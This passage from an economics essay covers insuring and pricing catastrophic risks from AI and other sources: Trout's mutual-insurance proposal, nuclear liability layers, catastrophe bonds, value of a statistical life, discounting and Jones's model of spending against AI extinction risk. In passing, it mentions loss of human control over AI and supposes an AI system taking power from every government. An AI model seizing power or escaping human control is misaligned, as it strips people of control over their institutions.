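| $200 billion | $1 billion |
| $950 billion | $4 billion |

Insurance cover of $200 billion is enough to make the $1 billion precaution worthwhile, even though it would pay for only a fifth of the harm. The premium is also a certain cost every year, so managers have to account for it even if they ignore the disaster itself because it lies beyond their 99% VaR.

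This depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and lowering the premium. If it charged $500 million either way, the insurance would not encourage the firm to take care. It could even make the firm more careless about smaller accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, a firm with $50 billion would have to pay for all of a $40 billion accident, but with $100 billion of cover at a flat premium, it would pay only the premium.

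Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, make them bear part of each loss, set safety conditions, fund research and refuse to pay after gross negligence. He expects these efforts to achieve least where companies already have good reasons to be careful. For example, a company tends to lose sales when its product injures its own customers, but it may not when an accident harms strangers. He therefore thinks insurers could do the most to prevent catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product.

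An insurer with many customers can also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI explains this with fire insurance. The owner of a fire-resistant house has no financial reason to count the protection it gives neighbouring houses, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does. AI safety research may work the same way. If five equally exposed developers could all use a result, the one that paid for it would get only a fifth of the benefit, while an insurer that covered all five would get the whole benefit, up to the limits of its policies.

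Trout proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the risk would stay with that company. He also finds that insurance works best when victims don't have to prove carelessness, or when the law directs all claims to one party, since the insurer then knows more clearly what it is covering.

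Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the article. He does not expect the proposed insurer to appear without a legal requirement.

Governments can enforce a requirement like this if they control access to something that companies need. To dock at nearly all major oil ports, tankers need insurance that covers spills, collisions and injuries. Shipowners' mutuals provide most of this insurance. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude in 2012 by cutting off their insurance.

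### Three layers of nuclear cover

The closest precedent for Trout's proposal is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because insurers could cover only a small part of what an accident might cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. In its present form, the act provides for compensation in three layers:

1. The operator buys private insurance of $500 million for each site.
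2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the next part of the bill. Each can owe roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the first two layers together come to around $16 billion.
3. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing more. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not set any money aside.

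The second layer gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of its competitors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance on their own property. Trout hopes for this kind of supervision. It is hard to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to it, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every reactor.

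In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion at the time. That is about twelve times the first two American layers combined, so most of a similar bill in the United States would fall in the third layer, where the law leaves an externality in place.

Removing a cap on liability does not ensure that an operator can pay. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, but the company could not meet the claims from its own resources, and the state took majority control in 2012.

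The second layer would also be hard to copy for AI because there are so few developers. Nuclear operators can spread $15 billion over about 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to raise $100 billion after an accident, each would owe $20 billion, which Anthropic could have paid from its cash in September 2026. If they had to raise $1 trillion, each would owe $200 billion, more than all the cash Anthropic had at the time. An accident serious enough to trigger the payments would probably also make it harder for every developer to raise money.

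### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

In July 2026, Trout returned to the subject with more than thirty co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list the dangers that ordinary insurance is not equipped to cover. They include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI systems. They propose that a dedicated mutual for developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support could together take on these risks. (The lead author and three of the others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the report notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.)

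A mutual has less reason than a commercial insurer to undercharge to win customers, because its members pay for the resulting losses. Members may also be more willing to tell a mutual about accidents and near misses than to tell an outside insurer. But a mutual of four or five firms would have little room to spread risk. If AI losses were as heavy-tailed as those in Chen, Embrechts and Wang's theorem, sharing them could leave every member worse off. A mutual might then be useful for inspecting its members but of little use for pooling their losses.

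Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. An insurer or company sells the bonds, and an independent trust holds the proceeds in safe assets. The investors receive interest plus a premium. If a specified disaster happens before the bonds mature, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the trust pays it to the insurer or company. Because the trust already holds the money when the disaster strikes, it doesn't matter whether the investors are judgment-proof.

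The premium also publicly indicates how likely investors think the disaster is. If a developer had issued $1 billion of such bonds and investors thought the annual risk was 0.5%, they would want at least $5 million a year on top of ordinary interest. Evidence that the developer had become less safe would raise the premium on its next bonds.

Catastrophe bonds would be hard to extend to AI for three reasons. First, many existing bonds pay out based on a measurement that anyone can check soon after the event, such as the strength of an earthquake at a given place. AI accidents have no comparable scale, and a bond that paid only after a court had settled the cause could leave victims waiting for years. Second, investors like these bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with share prices, whereas an AI disaster could hit shares in the companies on which stock markets now depend.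 Third, the existing market is small. In the mid-2020s, investors held only tens of billions of dollars of catastrophe bonds for all disasters combined.

A government could back all these arrangements, as several industry officials have already asked the American government to do. This would guarantee compensation up to a limit the government chose. But if the companies paid nothing for the guarantee, their risk would pass to taxpayers. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for a company taking less care because it expects a rescue. Charging a premium based on safety would reduce the problem, but officials would have to set the price that private insurers could not.

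### What happened with cyber insurance

For more than two decades, companies have been able to buy insurance against hacking and data theft, and many people expected insurers to make their customers more secure. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff treat cybersecurity as a warning against expecting too much from the same approach to AI.

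Some of the reasons appear in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), an earlier study co-written with Daniel Woods and based on interviews with more than sixty people who work on cyber incidents. After a breach, insurers commonly put the customer in touch with a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. The lawyer's first concern is often to keep damaging documents out of court, so some lawyers told investigators not to write a full report, or not to put their security recommendations in writing. This helped the customer in a lawsuit but deprived both the customer and its insurer of the best evidence about how to prevent the next breach.

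Trout lists other failures that critics have documented across insurance. Insurers have underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate, and encouraged customers to complete checklists that protect them in court without making anyone safer. A safety condition has little effect if customers can switch to an insurer that doesn't impose it.

Insurers have also tried to stop covering the largest cyber losses. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in 2024. Meanwhile, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers operate, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This was prudent for the insurers, but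 it removed cover for the events whose losses customers were least able to bear.

Insurers have sometimes pushed customers to reduce their risks. After losses from ransomware rose around 2020, many began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication. By then, frequent claims had shown insurers what was going wrong, and a fairly cheap remedy was available. Insurers would have neither frequent claims to learn from nor an obvious remedy for a rare AI catastrophe.

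Trout's proposal avoids some of these problems, since a single mutual with a handful of members would have no competitors to undercut it. But members could still hide information from it for legal reasons, and it would still have to judge dangers that had never produced a claim. The evidence from cyber insurance therefore counts more strongly against ordinary competitive insurance than against a compulsory mutual. Nuclear power is better evidence for the mutual, but nuclear operators used a technology that changed slowly and had a regulator that could shut them down.

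### The AI insurance market in 2026

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any one insurer, or perhaps all insurers together, could cover, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all, according to the National Law Review.

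Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about, so a prospectus warning that cover is unavailable is weak evidence on its own. But the policies on offer support the warning. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a report first written for the *Wall Street Journal*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

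Even ordinary legal claims have exceeded the insurance available. Anthropic agreed to settle a copyright case for $1.5 billion, thirty times Munich Re's limit, and its insurance did not pay the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also promised to compensate others for certain losses without limit. EconoFact says insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high.

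The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning that it falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have not charged separately for this risk and may not know how much of it they carry. Three providers are behind more than 80% of AI deployments, Trout and colleagues report, so a single faulty model could lead to claims under thousands of these policies at once.

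Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. By the middle of 2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have one. AIG, for instance, said it automatically adopts the standard forms that the data company Verisk writes for the industry. Bloomberg Law describes the use of the exclusions so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to them and said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on them.

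New policies written for AI also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Under either condition, an accident in which an advanced model behaves unexpectedly might not be covered.

Supporters of the market reply that even a small policy is useful, because an insurer often tests the customer's AI system before covering it. This argument is reasonable for common errors, which can cost the insurer money every year, but much less convincing for catastrophes. In the example of the firm and its $1 trillion accident, if the precaution cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, an insurer with a $50 million limit would save only $200,000 a year on average. It could not justify spending more than that to find out whether the firm had taken the precaution.

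Trout and colleagues think that companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data, standards and models of large accidents. That much cover would substantially help companies pay for lawsuits such as the copyright case. For societal-scale risks, they look to the mutual, bonds and public support described above, but developers could not buy or join any of these in 2026.

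They also estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could set off a wider slowdown that costs the economy several trillion dollars in lost output. Insurers would add to the loss if they suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly.

Most of those trillions in losses would still fall on others even if the developer and its insurers paid every valid claim. American courts generally don't let people sue for purely financial losses when the accident did not injure them or damage their property. A shop that closed because its customers had lost their jobs would have no claim, so the developer's VaR and insurance premium would not reflect the shop's losses.

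## Harms that a sum of money does not capture

Even if the law closed these gaps and made a developer count every outside loss, including the shop's, someone would still have to add the losses up. Finance measures losses in money, which works well for lost trade and ruined buildings. But a catastrophe also kills people and can destroy things that nobody buys or sells.

### How officials price a death

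Governments put a price on preventing deaths because they have to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version effective March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure each year for changes in prices and real incomes.

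Economists estimate the VSL from small risks, for example from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. A US Coast Guard memo explains the arithmetic with an earlier figure of $13.2 million. People will pay about $132 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each pay that much, together they spend $13.2 million and, on average, one fewer of them dies. The memo warns that this does not make any particular person's life worth $13.2 million.

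The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for safety and a poor guide to compensation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that no amount of money can compensate someone for being killed, and that people insure against lost income but not against grief. They still value preventing each expected death at about $9 million. They conclude that the emphasis should be on prevention when money cannot repair the harm.

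### From one death to billions

Estimates of the monetary cost of human extinction differ widely. Valuing eight billion deaths at $14.2 million each gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's output. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites a much lower figure, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion, which works out to about $75,000 for each person alive today.

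Multiplying the value people place on avoiding a small risk of death doesn't give the value they place on avoiding a large one, partly because people have limited budgets. Suppose someone whose savings and future earnings total $1 million would pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death. At the same rate, they would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 10% risk, which is more than they have. The rate also doesn't scale up when people are paid to take risks. A worker who accepts an extra $142 for a one in 100,000 risk would not accept $14.2 million for certain death.

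People also set these prices while thinking of their own death in a world that otherwise carries on, where their children still have schools and hospitals and other people still go to work. If a tenth of the population died at once, the survivors could lose much of that too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that smoking kills about 400,000 Americans a year and nobody calls it a catastrophe, but a natural disaster that killed as many would be a monumental catastrophe. At $14.2 million per death, the loss is valued at $5.7 trillion in both cases.

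Multiplying the number of deaths by a fixed monetary value per life makes the death of 99% of humanity 99% as bad as extinction. This leaves out the possibility that the 80 million survivors would rebuild, which extinction would eliminate.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made this the starting point of a lecture in May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists usually study shocks that are followed by a recovery. Leigh adds a term for survival to a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

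W = E [ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρt</sup> u(c<sub>t</sub>) S<sub>t</sub> dt ]

Here c<sub>t</sub> is consumption at time t, u is the benefit people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the formula reduces the weight of later years. S<sub>t</sub> is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a war or a depression, c falls and later recovers, but extinction removes every later year from the sum because S stays at 0.

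How bad extinction would be depends on whether future people count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of all the good lives that would have followed. We can't settle the question with market prices because, as Leigh observes, future people cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue.

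Irreversibility also matters for much smaller losses. Suppose a company could clear a forest today for a profit of $100 million. The forest contains a plant that has a 50% chance of yielding a medicine worth $180 million and a 50% chance of being useless, and researchers will know which in a year.

- If the company clears the forest now, it earns $100 million and destroys a plant worth $90 million on average. The net gain is $10 million.
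- If it waits, it clears the forest only if the plant turns out to be useless. That gives a 50% chance of earning $100 million, or $50 million on average, minus the cost of a year's delay.

Comparing $100 million with $90 million favours clearing the forest now. Both figures are correct, but the comparison leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which economists call option value. Clearing the forest would lose none of this value if someone could restore the plant afterwards.

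### Discounting

Economists usually give less weight to costs the further in the future they are. At a discount rate r, a loss of X in t years counts as X / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> today. Over long periods, the choice of rate greatly affects this value.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 5% | $7.6 billion |

The usual justification for discounting future losses is that money grows. If investments earn 5% a year, $7.6 billion set aside now will grow to $1 trillion in a century, which can then pay for repairs. This reasoning is sensible when money can repair the damage, but money cannot bring back the dead or an extinct species.

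Leigh says that much of economics uses discount rates of 3% to 5%, and that at 5%, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Few people would accept that. But at a rate of zero, people in the distant future count as much as people now, and because there could be trillions of them, almost any sacrifice by the present generation would seem worthwhile.

### Species, rights and control over institutions

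Economists can estimate a price for some things that have no market by asking people in surveys what they would pay to protect a species, or by looking at how much visitors spend to reach a national park. These estimates show that people care, which is useful when the species would otherwise be left out, but they do not mean that money can replace what is lost. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think, for example, that it would make no sense to send citizens cheques to restore their welfare after the 1988 fires that burned 1.6 million acres of forest in Yellowstone National Park.

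Rights are harder to price because what people would pay to protect them depends on how much money they have. Suppose a company would earn $20,000 by reading the private messages of ten people. One of them is rich and would pay $10,000 to prevent it, and the other nine are poor and would pay $100 each. Together they would pay only $10,900, so comparing the sums favours letting the company go ahead. If all ten were rich, they would pay $100,000, and the comparison would favour stopping it. A right to privacy protects people from having the matter decided this way.

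Citizens who lose control over their institutions and can no longer remove their rulers also lose the means of protecting everything else they value. Phillips-Robins includes authoritarian rule made possible by technology among future catastrophic risks. Such a regime could keep factories running and pay its debts, so national income and share prices might hardly change. Koessler and Schuett's definition of catastrophe covers severe disruption of the global order, but a purely financial measure could miss a disruption that left output intact.

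### Climate value at risk

Climate change shows how these omissions affect a real estimate. Dietz, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *‘Climate Value at Risk’ of global financial assets*, estimated how much climate change between 2015 and 2100 would reduce the value of the world's financial assets. Their method has three main steps:

1. A share or bond is worth the payments its owner will receive, discounted to the present.
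2. Over the long run, company profits stay at a roughly constant share of national income. Payments from a worldwide portfolio should therefore grow at about the same rate as the world economy.
3. The loss from climate change is the difference between the value of these payments with and without climate damage to economic growth.

Dietz and colleagues got the growth figures from an extended version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. They ran it many times with different assumptions about productivity growth, how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and how much damage severe warming does.

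| Emissions | Average loss | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1.8% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Cuts that give a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

With $143.3 trillion of assets, the business-as-usual losses average $2.5 trillion and reach $24.2 trillion, or 16.9%, at the 99th percentile. Dietz and colleagues use "climate VaR" for the whole range of losses, so they can speak of an "expected" climate VaR of 1.8%. By the usual definition, only the percentiles are VaRs. Like any VaR, the 16.9% figure does not show how large the losses are in the worst 1% of cases.

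The figure covers damage to buildings and equipment, and lower output from the same workers and machines. It leaves out the cost of cutting emissions, which Dietz and colleagues examine separately. Harm to people's health and to nature counts only where the model turns it into lost output. Dietz and colleagues note that if this harm is greater than the model's damages, cutting emissions is worth more to society than to investors.

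If a flood killed 100,000 farmers who each produced $1,000 worth of food a year, the world would lose $100 million of yearly output, less than a millionth of the total, and the effect on financial assets would be close to zero. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL), the same deaths would cost $1.42 trillion. A VSL adjusted for the farmers' own incomes would be far lower, because it is based on what people can afford to pay to reduce their risk of death.

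The tail estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. Most of the losses come after 2050, so raising the initial discount rate from about 4% to 7% cuts the 99th percentile from 16.9% to 7.7%, though Dietz and colleagues consider 7% hard to justify. A different assumption about the damage from severe warming cuts the 16.9% to 9.6%.

The estimate is still useful to a pension fund. Once Dietz and colleagues include the cost of cutting emissions, assets are worth 0.2% more on average if warming stays below 2°C than under business as usual. Investors would do better under business as usual in about 65% of the simulations, but limiting warming raises the average because it avoids very large losses in a minority of them.

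*Does regulators’ favourite climate risk metric measure up?* reported that the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, both backed climate value at risk, but that practitioners would need persuading.

### The actuaries' alternative

Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) instead apply the actuarial idea of solvency to the planet in *Planetary Solvency*, a report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. Actuaries calculate whether insurers and pension funds are solvent, meaning they can keep paying what they owe. Planetary solvency is the Earth's ability to keep supplying the food, water, energy and stable climate on which society depends.

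Trust and colleagues argue that common climate risk assessments understate economic damage because they exclude many of the most severe risks and the possibility of ruin. Ruin here means a loss of prosperity through severe social and economic disruption. Trust and colleagues call these assessments "precisely wrong, rather than being roughly right".

The report calls for an independent body to assess the risks every year and report to the UN Security Council. Governments would set limits on damage to the planet and track several indicators, including health, equality, food and water as well as the economy. According to illuminem, the report includes an illustrative scale that covers deaths and harm to nature and society alongside lost national income. A reader can see from it that a risk is catastrophic for human life even if it is moderate for the economy.

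The report also recommends reverse stress testing, in which an analyst assumes that an insurer has failed and works backwards to find what could have caused it. This method is better suited to catastrophes than an ordinary stress test because the analyst cannot stop at moderate scenarios.

Trust and colleagues note that the usual carbon budgets for "net zero" give only a 50% chance of keeping warming well below 2°C. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of failure, but the contrast supports the claim that governments have accepted more risk for the planet than they allow an insurance company to take.

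The argument depends on the claim that nothing can substitute for what nature provides. This is too strong as a general rule, since a city can build a treatment plant to replace a wetland that cleans its water. The claim is much more convincing for a stable climate or the soil that grows the world's staple crops. A single total in money treats all of these as interchangeable, so growth elsewhere could appear to make up for the loss of farmland that people need to survive.

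Even with separate indicators and limits, governments still have to make trade-offs. If staying within a climate limit costs $50 billion a year, a government has to decide whether to spend that money on climate or on hospitals, and either decision implies a rough price for the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

### The dismal theorem

Trust and colleagues object that economic assessments leave out ruin. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, including it makes the expected cost of climate change infinite. According to Phillips-Robins's summary of this result, known as the dismal theorem, society should then spend almost all its income to prevent a catastrophe.

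1. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. One official range gives a 90% chance of between 2°C and 5°C, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C.
2. The shape of the tail beyond 5°C is also unknown. With a normal distribution, warming above about 6°C is very unlikely. With a heavy tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above 10°C. Limited data push the analyst towards a heavy tail, because the estimate of how widely outcomes vary may itself be wrong.
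3. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to express this is to let utility, the benefit people get from consumption c, equal −1/c. Utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. The expected loss is each loss of utility multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. If utility falls faster than the probabilities shrink, the total is infinite.

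This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate the fourth step. Consumption today is 1, which gives a utility of −1. If consumption falls to a tenth of that, utility falls to −10, a loss of 9.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance with a heavy tail | Chance × loss | Chance with a thin tail | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.01% | 0.0099 |
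| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.01% | 0.0999 | 0.0001% | 0.000999 |

With the heavy tail, each further row adds about 0.1, so the total has no limit. With the thin tail, it stays at about 0.1. (Weitzman's proof concerns the value of one extra unit of consumption, which rises even faster in the worst outcomes.)

With the heavy tail, the average loss in money is only about 1% of consumption, since nobody can lose more than everything. The average loss of welfare is infinite because the last bits of consumption matter so much to people who have almost nothing else. Average financial loss does not measure this effect.

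Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about tails and preferences. The thin-tailed column shows why the assumption about tails matters. To see why preferences matter, suppose utility is the square root of consumption. Losing everything then lowers utility by just 1 unit, and the heavy-tailed total is finite and very small. Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but denied that the theorem makes ordinary economic analysis useless for most uncertain problems.

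Phillips-Robins notes that people accept some risk of death in everyday life in return for other things they want, which would be irrational if death were infinitely bad. Extinction also puts a lower limit on utility, but the expected loss then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. In the example, the expected loss is 0.2 if consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of today's level, and 0.6 if the limit is a millionth.

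Weitzman had anticipated this problem. He set the limit in his model using something like a value of a statistical life (VSL) for civilisation as a whole, and showed that the result grows without bound as that value rises. Nordhaus's objection makes the result finite in most practical cases, but the cost of a catastrophe still depends heavily on a price for civilisation that nobody can observe.

### When no price means a price of zero

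One possible response to these objections is to stop pricing harms. In January 2026, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. It argued that its old estimates gave "a false sense of precision", as the journalist Umair Irfan reported.

The EPA continued to state the costs to industry in dollars. According to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, one updated rule would cost companies about $22.6 million a year, but the assessment gave no dollar value for its health effects to compare with that cost. At $14.2 million per life, preventing two deaths a year would be worth more than the rule's annual cost.

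Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, denied that the agency was ignoring deaths and said it still considered lives saved. In principle, it could do that without putting a dollar value on them. But the experts Irfan interviewed, several of whom were officials under the previous administration, expected weaker rules in practice. Planet Detroit reported that Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing such risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

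Catastrophes are often valued at zero. In 2022, Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessments by American regulators of preventing pandemics, bioterrorist attacks or hostile AI. Some climate models the government used left out extreme warming. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

The main rival to cost-benefit analysis is the precautionary principle. Its versions differ, but broadly it tells governments to act against extreme threats even if nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins objects that it often can't decide between two policies. For example, research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic or help to stop one. A strict version that avoids the worst possible outcome would reject a new heart drug over a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious danger, even if the drug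 was expected to save thousands of lives.

Phillips-Robins recommends that regulators start with cost-benefit analysis and then explain in words why a policy makes sense. The explanation protects against what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. If the value of preventing extinction is high enough, almost any project said to reduce the risk will look better than cutting air pollution. He suggests being most suspicious of the largest claims, because a claim to save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim to save ten.

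This is a sensible compromise and fits the purpose for which officials developed the value of a statistical life (VSL). A regulator can use $14.2 million to choose between two safety measures without believing that the money could make up for a death.

### How much to spend on preventing extinction by AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this approach to human extinction. He asks what share of national income people should give up to reduce the risk, assuming that the development of AI goes ahead. His central case makes these assumptions:

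- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Each amount equal to a full year's national income halves the part that spending can still remove.
- Each life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption. Future generations count for nothing.
- Benefits count for 1% less with each year of delay.

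People in the model spend on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. Their best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income in total. This spending removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

The answer is so large because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth roughly $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American income per head. The model then reduces this amount because the danger is ten years away and half of it can't be removed. It also accounts for the budget problem with the VSL, since giving up income hurts more as people have less left.

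Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The results averaged 8.1% of income a year. Leigh's lecture attributes a figure above 8% to Jones's central case, but that figure matches this average.

| Case | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
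| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

In 33% of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the central case buys about $3 worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it.

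The weakest assumption in Jones's analysis is how much safety the money buys. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks, but nobody knows what a year's national income would achieve if a country spent it on AI safety. Jones tries a wide range of values, but the ranges are invented, so averaging over them doesn't measure the effect. He also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in response to that disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, but as he admits, this doesn't show that 4% was the right amount.

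Jones's more modest conclusion is better supported. In 65% of the simulations, the best choice was to spend at least 1% of national income, which is more than $310 billion a year for the United States (Gilson 2026). Jones told Gilson in an interview that the right amount was far more than anyone was spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments from the vast number of future people because those arguments would demand extreme sacrifices that a democratic government could not impose on its citizens.

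Jones's central case leaves out much of what makes extinction different from many separate deaths. Including future generations nearly doubles the best level of spending, so on that point the central figure is probably too low. The calculation also omits the loss of rights or of control over institutions, so it would show no loss if an AI system took power from every government without killing anyone.

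## Thresholds for harm to the public, from nuclear safety to AI law

Safety regulators decide how much danger a chemical plant or nuclear reactor may impose on its neighbours. Many start by counting deaths instead of putting a monetary value on them, and limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. In recent years, lawmakers and AI companies have also written thresholds for AI disasters, but most of these specify only the size of the disaster.

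### How an F-N curve works

An F-N curve shows how often an analyst expects accidents that kill N or more people. The number of deaths, N, runs along the horizontal axis and the frequency, F, runs up the vertical axis. Suppose a hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Accidents of this kind per million years | Accidents with N or more deaths per million years (F) | Limit on F |
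|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 2,000 |
| Explosion | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Gas release | 500 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

A frequency of 100 per million years is a chance of one in 10,000 each year. F is the total frequency of accidents at least as deadly as the one in that row, so for the explosion it is 100 + 50 = 150.

The last column comes from a limit line, which a regulator draws on the same graph. Here the line is F = 10,000 / N per million years. If the plant's curve rises above the line at any point, the regulator treats the risk as unacceptable. This plant meets the limit for accidents with at least 5 or at least 50 deaths but exceeds it for accidents with at least 500. The owner could meet the limit by cutting gas releases from 50 to 20 per million years, or by storing less gas so that a release would kill fewer people. If a release killed 200 people instead of 500,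 the limit would be 50 per million years, which the plant would just meet.

This line allows an accident ten times as deadly to happen a tenth as often. A plant whose curve followed the line exactly would have a Pareto tail with an index of 1, so accidents that kill thousands would add as much to its average yearly death toll as accidents that kill dozens. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. The Dutch line for hazardous plants requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times rarer.

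Regulators set very different limits on the risk of deadly accidents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss figures were one in a billion and one in 100 billion, both 100,000 times lower. Part of the gap may reflect what each limit covers, since an accident can happen in many more places across a country's transport network than in a single tunnel.

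### Official criteria in Britain and the United States

The limit line in the example passes through a point set by a real British criterion. The criterion appears in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes decisions. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

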